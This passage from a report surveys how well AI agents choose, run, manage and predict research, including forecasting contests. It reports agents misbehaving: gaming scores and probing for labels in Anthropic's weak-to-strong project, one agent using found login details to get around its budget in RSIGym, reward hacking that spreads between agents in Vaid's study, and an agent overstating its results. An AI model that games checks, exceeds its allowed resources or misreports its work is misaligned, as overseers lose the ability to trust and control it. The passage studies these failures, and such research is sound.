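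Much of Fable 5's shortfall came from pairs of proposals that answered the same question. With the questions visible, Fable was right on only 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of pairs that answered different questions, which is not far below the researchers' 76%. The models were told to judge the quality of the ideas and not how closely they answered the question, but they tended to favour the closer answer. Hiding the question raised Fable's accuracy on the same-question pairs to 47%. There are only 18 such pairs, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern was common among the other models. It would be a problem in a model that manages research, because a manager has to recognise when a team is asking the wrong question.

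### Experimental results and expert opinion

TasteVal and Anthropic's test both show rapid improvement, but TASTE doesn't. Seven models took both TasteVal and TASTE, and they appear here roughly in order of release:

| Model | TasteVal compute multiplier | TASTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
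| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% |

Opus 5 used experimental computing time about eleven times as efficiently as Opus 4.5 but was no better at predicting which proposals researchers would prefer.

TASTE may be too small to detect the improvement, since each accuracy figure could be off by about ten percentage points. The two tests also demand different abilities. In a typical TasteVal run, Opus 5 proposed about 22 experiments and could revise its ideas after each result, while on TASTE it had to judge an idea without running any experiments. Anthropic's test falls between the two, because the model could study the results of earlier work but could not try its own suggestion.

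If an expert and a model disagree about which TasteVal experiment will work, running both will show who is right, but a model that disagrees with the expert about a TASTE proposal loses the point even if the expert is mistaken. Baig and colleagues found that 23% of the disagreements between their researchers came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is much harder to settle by experiment.

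Expert opinion can also change after ideas are tested. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites work by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than people's. After researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

But scoring by results works only when an experiment is cheap enough to run and people agree on what to measure. It might take years to learn whether a proposal for a new field of safety research was worthwhile, so expert opinion may be the only guide a laboratory has when it must decide.

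Kanke's own study combines the two approaches. Six models each read seven recent papers about language models, proposed five small experiments for each paper and ranked them. A separate agent attempted all of the experiments, and three models then judged them after seeing the results. The judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new.

The models were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing between them. The experiment a model ranked first was also the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The models tended to write down obvious ideas first, and then ranked their ideas in roughly the order they had written them.

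The test had no human comparison, and two of the three judges were also among the models under test. The models were also told that every experiment would run whatever they chose, so they may have ranked them less carefully than they would with a real budget. Still, the result fits TASTE's findings better than TasteVal's. Models seem much better at improving their choices as results come in than at picking the right experiment from a list beforehand.

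### Designing experiments and choosing problems

In the language-data task, the participant decides how to select the text. Somebody else has decided that data selection is worth studying, that all nine languages should count equally, and that predicting text is the right measure of success. If customers' main complaint were that the model made mistakes in arithmetic, even a perfect solution to this task would do little to help. The task therefore tests whether the participant can design experiments to reach a given goal, but not whether it can choose which goal deserves the time and money.

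Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it describes how its employees' work changes with experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button, and a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter.

None of these tests measures that ability directly, but Kanke's comes closest, because the models could use each paper as a starting point for any question. The models mostly stayed close to the paper. About 66% of their experiments built on it, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. In 44% of cases, the experiment matched one on a list of obvious next steps that models had drawn up from the paper alone.

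Different models also tended to have the same idea. For one paper, about generating text faster, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's reasoning. A laboratory that let models set its research agenda might therefore get less variety than it would expect from the number of agents. The models still differed, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposing two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the papers in ways the judges considered non-obvious.

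Baig and colleagues also ran an informal trial in December 2025. They entered two proposals in the selection of projects for an Anthropic research fellowship, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. Nobody noticed. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The team had picked these two from 40, so the result partly reflects human taste, and the trial predates the models that did best on TasteVal.

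Anthropic argues that models' weakness at choosing problems may not hold AI research back much. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. If agents did everything except set the direction, each researcher could direct far more work.

That argument depends on people being able to keep up. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When experiments become easy to design and code but still need scarce computing time, choosing between them becomes a larger part of the work. Kanke proposes testing this choice by giving agents a fixed research budget to divide among their own ideas, letting them revise the plan after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

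## Projects and teams run by AI agents

Dividing a research budget, as Kanke proposes, is only one of a manager's duties. A manager also has to choose the problem, split up the work, decide when to stop, and check the result. During 2026 several groups delegated some of these duties to agents working alone or in teams. In every case people chose the problem, but the groups differed widely in which other duties they delegated.

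### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

Safety researchers expect that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. If the strong model only learns to imitate those labels, it reproduces the errors too. A good training method would get it to use its existing capabilities to outperform the weaker model.

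In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of giving this problem to a team of agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models as teacher and student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

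The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for their experiments.

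The comparison somewhat favours the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their gain may come from overfitting to the test.

People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments, analysed the results, and shared findings and code with each other through a forum. Anthropic later said that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction.

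In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers did, but much less than the team with separate starting points.

More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. In trial runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no set workflow, which tended to test an idea using little computing time before starting a full training run. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing time after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction.

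The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. When the task was to judge whether a piece of code worked, agents ran the code. Agents worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when the researchers tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified the affected entries.

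The best method also worked on other data, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance.

That trial is weak evidence either way. It covered a single method, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment rather than 97%. Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented it too simply. But they found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. A laboratory that wants better production models would have to test for this before relying on such a result.

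Anthropic picked this problem because it has a single objective score, which most safety problems lack. The company suggests that running huge numbers of cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste. That could be right, but only where the score is hard to cheat, and people would still have to design such a score, which is difficult.

### Agents in charge of a whole study

Early in 2026, agents working alone were still bad at running a study from start to finish. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five well-regarded AI papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring code and the older methods it had improved on. An agent running on GPT-5 had to invent something better than the older methods, with one chip, 12 hours and $10 to spend on the model.

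The agent succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the method from the original paper, so it was capable of good research but very unreliable. On average it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

Many of its failures came from poor management. It committed to ideas without basic checks and started expensive runs before confirming that the code worked. In one run it reported that its work was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. Its results got worse when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a tool for running experiments in parallel. In one case it started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

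Other agents made similar mistakes. One running on Claude Opus 4.5 checked a log file at least six times over eight hours, noticed that the file had stopped changing, and kept waiting for a training run that had already crashed.

A bigger budget didn't solve the problem. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, which the agent mostly used for retries. Telling the agent the main idea of the missing method didn't make it succeed reliably either, which suggests that it was limited more by its ability to carry out ideas than by the ideas themselves.

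By the summer, agents had become much better at carrying out the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate allowance for chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

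The agent did all the engineering. It repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent managed its time and money badly. In one project it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In both, it dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and it finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Its AI reviewer never recommended accepting its drafts and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, but the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

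Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a larger test with 56 research tasks that physicists based on their own work, also found that judgement is a bigger problem than execution. No system passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, and the main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition.

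Agents do much better when they have a score to improve and plenty of room to improve it. *JANUS* (2026), a system that predicts results and then tests its predictions, beat every human baseline on 43.3% of the tasks in a benchmark of machine-learning methods. The tasks differ from ResearchGym's, so the difference between the two success rates doesn't measure progress between February and October.

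*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test Kanke wants, because its agents had to decide how to spend a fixed budget. Each agent had $500 per benchmark to improve an open model, and could change the model's training data, training settings and harness (the software through which the model uses tools). Six agents each worked on five benchmarks, and they raised the model's score in 29 of the 30 cases.

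The agents spent very different shares of their budgets. GPT-6 Sol spent only 6.5% of its total budget and improved the model least. On two benchmarks, it submitted its work without finishing any evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 83% but came second to Claude Opus 5, which spent less. No agent ran out of time, so those that stopped early chose to.

Of four runs repeated with the budget doubled to $1,000, one improved clearly, two improved slightly and one got worse. Some of these differences are probably luck, because there was only one run in each setting. The agents could also test their work on the same tasks that decided their final scores, and there was no human comparison. Meng and colleagues therefore show that agents can get some benefit from spending a research budget, but not that they spend it as well as a person would.

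Meng and colleagues had to stop another run because Opus 5 had got around its budget. It found login details for a channel outside the budget and sent test requests to about 14 models, checking its balance before and after to confirm that it wasn't being charged. An AI monitor detected this after the agent had spent about six cents.

### Splitting work among many agents

A laboratory with thousands of agents also needs a way to divide the work among them. In Anthropic's project, people did this by assigning starting points. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), the agents divided the work themselves, without a central planner.

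Their team had nine agents, three of which mainly proposed experiments while the other six ran them. The process had four steps:

1. The agents read the task and the best solution so far, then suggested directions and criticised each other's suggestions on a shared forum.
2. They formed teams, each with one direction to pursue.
3. The teams ran experiments in parallel and recorded every result, including the failures, where all the agents could see it.
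4. When a team stopped making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopened the discussion and could merge, split or close teams.

On a language-model training task, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. When both then started from the team's best solution, the team found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. The team's advantage was less certain on 24 biomedical tasks, where it ranked on average at the 74th percentile against human entries (standard error 6 points) and the single agent ranked at the 66th (standard error 7 points).

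Gao and colleagues gave both sides the same computing power for experiments, but didn't count what the nine agents used to read and argue. For the biomedical tasks, they also gave the agents a list of general approaches to encourage variety. The agents organised themselves, but people supplied the goal, the score, the computing power and the rules of discussion.

OpenAI used a far larger team in September 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth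 and others that it can break down.

About 100 agents then unexpectedly solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

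The agents did the mathematics, but people made the major decisions about what the agents should work on. Nobody tested whether the agents would have made the same choice after the Euler result.

Mathematics also suits very large teams because a computer can check a proof. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to turn the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If only one of 10,000 agents produces a valid proof, the checker can identify it. Most AI research has no such checker. Finding out which of 10,000 proposed training methods work in a frontier model requires expensive training runs, and some methods will look good by chance.

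### Cheating that spreads between agents

Without a reliable checker, a manager may have to accept whatever scores well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects a team. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

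Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault, while a cheating agent made the test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

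Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission and that the cheat itself shows other agents a method that passes. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But on another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

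Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted a cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary research, because honest work couldn't pass Vaid's tests and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the conditions are plausible, since Anthropic's agents shared code through a forum, were trying to raise a score and found several ways to cheat.

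A human manager who accepts work based on its score faces this danger as much as an AI manager does. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and letting honest agents warn the team before then. Reversing a bad decision also helps, but only partly, since copying fell from 96% to 68% after agents were told in a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance.

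### Which duties agents have carried out

| Project or test | Who chose the problem | Who split the work | Who set the budget | Who decided when to stop | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong project | People | People gave starting points, agents did the rest | People | Unclear | Automatic score, then people |
| ResearchGym | People | The agent | People | The agent, within a limit | Automatic score, with an AI inspector |
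| Two unpublished papers | People | The agent | People | The agent, though people extended the deadline | The original researchers |
| RSIGym | People | The agent | People, but the agent chose how to spend it | The agent | Automatic score and audits |
| AutoScientists | People | The agents | People | Agents closed teams, within a limit on experiments | Automatic score |
| Navier–Stokes | People | People formed the groups, agents worked together within them | People, who also moved agents between problems | The search ended with a proof | Computer proof checker |

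Agents have split up work, spent budgets, dropped unpromising directions and decided when a project was finished. People chose the problems and set the spending limits, and in most cases a computer could score the results. Agents have been least reliable at deciding when to stop. The agent with $3,000 gave up on its best ideas too soon, and GPT-6 Sol submitted work it had barely tested, though both had plenty of money left.

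None of these cases tested whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem or decide how much money a project deserves. No agent had to divide chips between projects that had no common score, which is much of a laboratory head's job. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes but does not test a system in which agents compete for computing power by writing grant applications and a person controls the overall allocation. No agent had to authorise a frontier training run or a model's release either.

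There has also been no direct comparison between human and AI managers. A fair test would give each the same team of agents, the same budget and the same problem. Until someone runs one, it will be hard to tell whether a project failed because of a bad manager or a weak team.

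## Predicting experiments and forecasting progress

A manager who could predict an experiment's result could skip it and use the computing power elsewhere. If a laboratory has sixteen proposals and can run only three, even imperfect predictions raise its chance of running the best one, provided they are better than guesswork. Bad predictions can do harm, though. Kirgis and colleagues' agent may have dropped its most ambitious ideas because it wrongly predicted that larger experiments would fail.

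### Choosing between two ideas

In 2025, off-the-shelf models could not predict which of two research ideas would work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods that conference papers had compared on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Given a description of both methods, a model had to pick the one that had won on more of the benchmarks. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs came out after the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended, so the answers could not have been in that data.

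GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. Stronger models such as o3 did hardly any better, even when an agent found and summarised related papers for them. Training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners raised its accuracy to 77%.

The researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in the opposite order the second time, and marked the model wrong if it changed its answer. Someone guessing at random each time would get both answers right on only a quarter of the questions, so the untrained models may have known a little more than a score of 52% suggests.

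Human experts found the task hard too. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, tried 45 of the pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. The best researchers on each topic, whom Wen, Si and colleagues picked afterwards using the same 45 pairs, got 27 right (60.0%). With so few pairs, this is better evidence that experts struggle to predict results than that the system is superior.

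### Predicting a score

The size of a gain matters as well as which idea wins, because a small gain may not be worth a week of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can predict exact scores, using 1,173 experiments that models and human experts had run on four of TasteVal's tasks. For each experiment, a model read the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same run with their scores, then predicted the new score.

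Scores might move by whole points in one task and by thousandths in another. To make errors comparable across tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the model's error by the average change in score between consecutive experiments so far in the run. Suppose the scores so far are 0.50, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.58. The changes are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, which average 0.04. If the model predicts 0.60 for the next experiment and the result is 0.62, its error is 0.02 and its scaled error is 0.02 divided by 0.04, or 0.5. They cap the scaled error at 2 so that a few wild guesses don't dominate the average.

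Predicting that every experiment will repeat the last score requires no knowledge of AI and gives an average scaled error of 0.608. Predicting the run's best score so far gives 0.561. No forecaster could reach zero, because scores vary randomly between repeated runs. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated a noise floor of 0.211, which is the error that even someone who knew each experiment's true average score would have.

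Models have an error near 0.41, about halfway from the baseline of 0.608 to the estimated noise floor of 0.211. In the example above, they would miss by about 0.016 when scores typically change by 0.04. Measured from the stronger baseline of 0.561, they have closed a little over 40% of the gap. But the estimated noise floor is probably too low because it ignores differences in how the Coder carries out the same description, so the models may be closer to the real limit than they appear.

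The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024. If the trend continues, future models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031). Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a curve that levels off at the noise floor, so the date assumes that models will eventually reach it.

TasteVal's compute multiplier has improved much faster, doubling every three months. Models may have become more efficient mainly by drawing better conclusions from results rather than by predicting them better. However, small improvements in prediction could also save a lot of computing time.

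Models can predict fairly well even without earlier results from the same project. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how 269 changes to working code would affect scores in eight past data-science contests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would go up or down 82% of the time. Its R², a measure of how closely its predictions followed the results, was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Accuracy varied between contests, from an R² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

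Bansal and colleagues use R² to estimate how much a model's predictions help in choosing ideas. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks highest achieves, on average, √R² of the gain that the best idea offers over an average one. For Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%.

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimated large changes. When a result was two standard deviations from no change, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 standard deviations on average. That doesn't mean its predictions should have been bolder, because a forecaster who can't tell which ideas will be big successes should make moderate predictions. The line they fitted to Opus 5.5's predictions has a slope of 0.61. Dividing R² by that slope gives an average actual change of 0.8 for each unit of predicted change, so its predicted changes were, if anything, slightly too large.

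### Learning from past experiments

A laboratory has records of thousands of experiments, including many that failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such records help in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They assembled 2,653 experiments from nine research setups, which included training small language models, improving models' maths and coding, and making a model run faster. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $430,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for that chip.

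Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from changes whose results it had not seen, and Wang and colleagues compared its ranking of the changes with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across five setups, the average correlation was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with past results from the same setup.

Records of past results improved predictions more than a better model or more reasoning did. In one setup, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the worst model with records had a correlation of 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.62 of the best model without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but giving it records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

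Wang and colleagues then had the model choose among sixteen proposals with enough budget to run three, as a manager might. A random choice of three includes the best proposal 19% of the time (3 in 16). They measured the gain lost as the difference in gain between the best of all sixteen proposals and the best of the three chosen.

In one setup, a model learns to write code through reinforcement learning. Suppose the best proposal would raise its benchmark score by 10 points. Random choice fell short of the best proposal by 4.2 points on average, for an expected gain of about 5.8. Opus 5's choices fell short by 2.2 points without records of earlier experiments, for a gain of 7.8, and by 0.8 points with records of 34 experiments, for a gain of 9.2. Running all sixteen proposals would guarantee the full 10 points but would take more than five times as many experiments.

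| Setup | Random choice | Average of similar past experiments | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (thousandths of a bit per byte) | 13.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Training a diffusion language model (same unit) | 10.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Teaching maths from a stronger model's answers (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
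| Teaching code by reinforcement learning (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.12 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Making a model run faster (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 1.62 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

The figures show the average gain lost, so lower is better. Bits per byte measure how badly a model predicts text. Opus 5 with records did best in four of the five setups. In the fifth, averaging the results of the most similar past experiments worked better.

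Records from other setups also helped, though less. When Opus 5 had no results from the setup in question, records from four others raised its average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Simply averaging results from the other setups did badly, because the same change can have different effects in different setups. For example, variants of the training method Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so averaging predicted that one variant would improve a setup called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without seeing any records, predicted that it would make the model worse by 0.035.

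The advantage lasted over several rounds of research. In a simulated project with eight rounds of three experiments each, starting with records from the same setup raised the best gain found by 15.8%. However, all of this work involved small models, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether records of small experiments help predict frontier training runs, where a wrong prediction costs the most.

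### Predicting their own success

Before assigning a job, a manager also has to estimate whether the agent will finish it. Models are too optimistic about this. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying, and all of them overestimated their success rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

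Models were still overconfident as of October 2026. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a command-line task and estimated their chance of success before attempting it. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, overestimating its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was the most, at 38 to 41 points. Every model gave lower estimates on the harder of the two benchmarks, but its estimates fell by less than its success rate did.

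A steady bias is easy to correct. If a model always overestimates its chances of success by 15 points, a manager can subtract 15. A model that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones is much less useful, because a manager can't correct its estimates to work out which jobs to give it. Most of the models in the Python tests could tell the two apart better than chance.

Agents' estimates of their own success also depend on when and how they are asked. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to distinguish success from failure better before starting than when reviewing their finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates.

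Training also helps. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches what happens. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would go wrong. Spotting failing tasks earlier would still help a manager decide when to assign a job to a stronger model. The evidence comes mostly from a small model playing text-based games.

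### AI forecasters and human forecasters

Forecasting events over months is a different skill, and people have practised it for decades. Those with the best records are called superforecasters. The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens, and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

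The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. Someone who always gave the right answer a probability of 68% would score about the same as GPT-4.5, and someone who always gave it 72% would match the superforecasters. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

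By July 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model combine them.

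The claim is weaker because the human scores date from 2024 and the institute has to adjust them statistically to compare them with today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly objects to this. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

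The other weakness is that on some questions ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone improved on that price. As of 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters and the best AI system.

Live contests don't rely on the outdated human scores. The forecasting site Metaculus has ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems, and compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best systems. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Neither 2026 result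 is statistically distinguishable from a tie. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in another Metaculus contest that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best AI systems and the best people are now about equally good at forecasting general questions about the next few months.

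### Forecasts of AI progress

No published test appears to have compared models with people specifically on forecasts of AI progress. Metaculus included questions about AI in its spring contest, but reported results by question format, such as yes-or-no or numerical, not by subject. Many questions about AI also concern business events. One asked whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 2026, which a forecaster could answer well without knowing how fast research was going.

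The closest systematic evidence is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers science as a whole. It tested six models on questions based on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. The models were good at recognising how a result would come about, with GPT-5.4 picking the right method out of four 79% of the time. But when asked whether a particular result would appear by a certain date, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

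The models also predicted that results would come later than they did. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average for results that came out after its training data ended. For example, it predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would come in November 2029, but it came in December 2025.

Some of that delay arises because Wu and colleagues included only results that had appeared by March 2026. A forecaster might reasonably think that a result could come at any time between 2025 and 2029 and name 2027 as the best guess. That guess would be too late for every such result in the set, since the ones that took longer were left out. The yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, but many depended on small details of a finding, which are weak evidence about the general pace of research. The study also predates the current generation of models.

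Forecasters have clearly missed at least one development in AI itself. In summer 2026, human and AI superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September. The Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.05)², or 0.90; the worst possible score is 1.

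One such miss doesn't prove the forecasters were bad. If someone gives twenty forecasts of 5%, one of those events should happen on average, and the average Brier score would still be excellent, at 0.05. Astral Codex Ten cites some experts who take this view. They think progress in different areas of AI is so closely linked that the misses of recent years amount to one large mistake.

Others think that good forecasting habits work badly on AI. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust a little for the present case. In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own AI systems to favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for most questions, but it would mislead a forecaster in a field where the time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months. Favouring the status quo may also explain why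 AI forecasters underestimate AI progress even though models overestimate their own chances on individual tasks.

### The record of human forecasts

Most recent human forecasts of AI have underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

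| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
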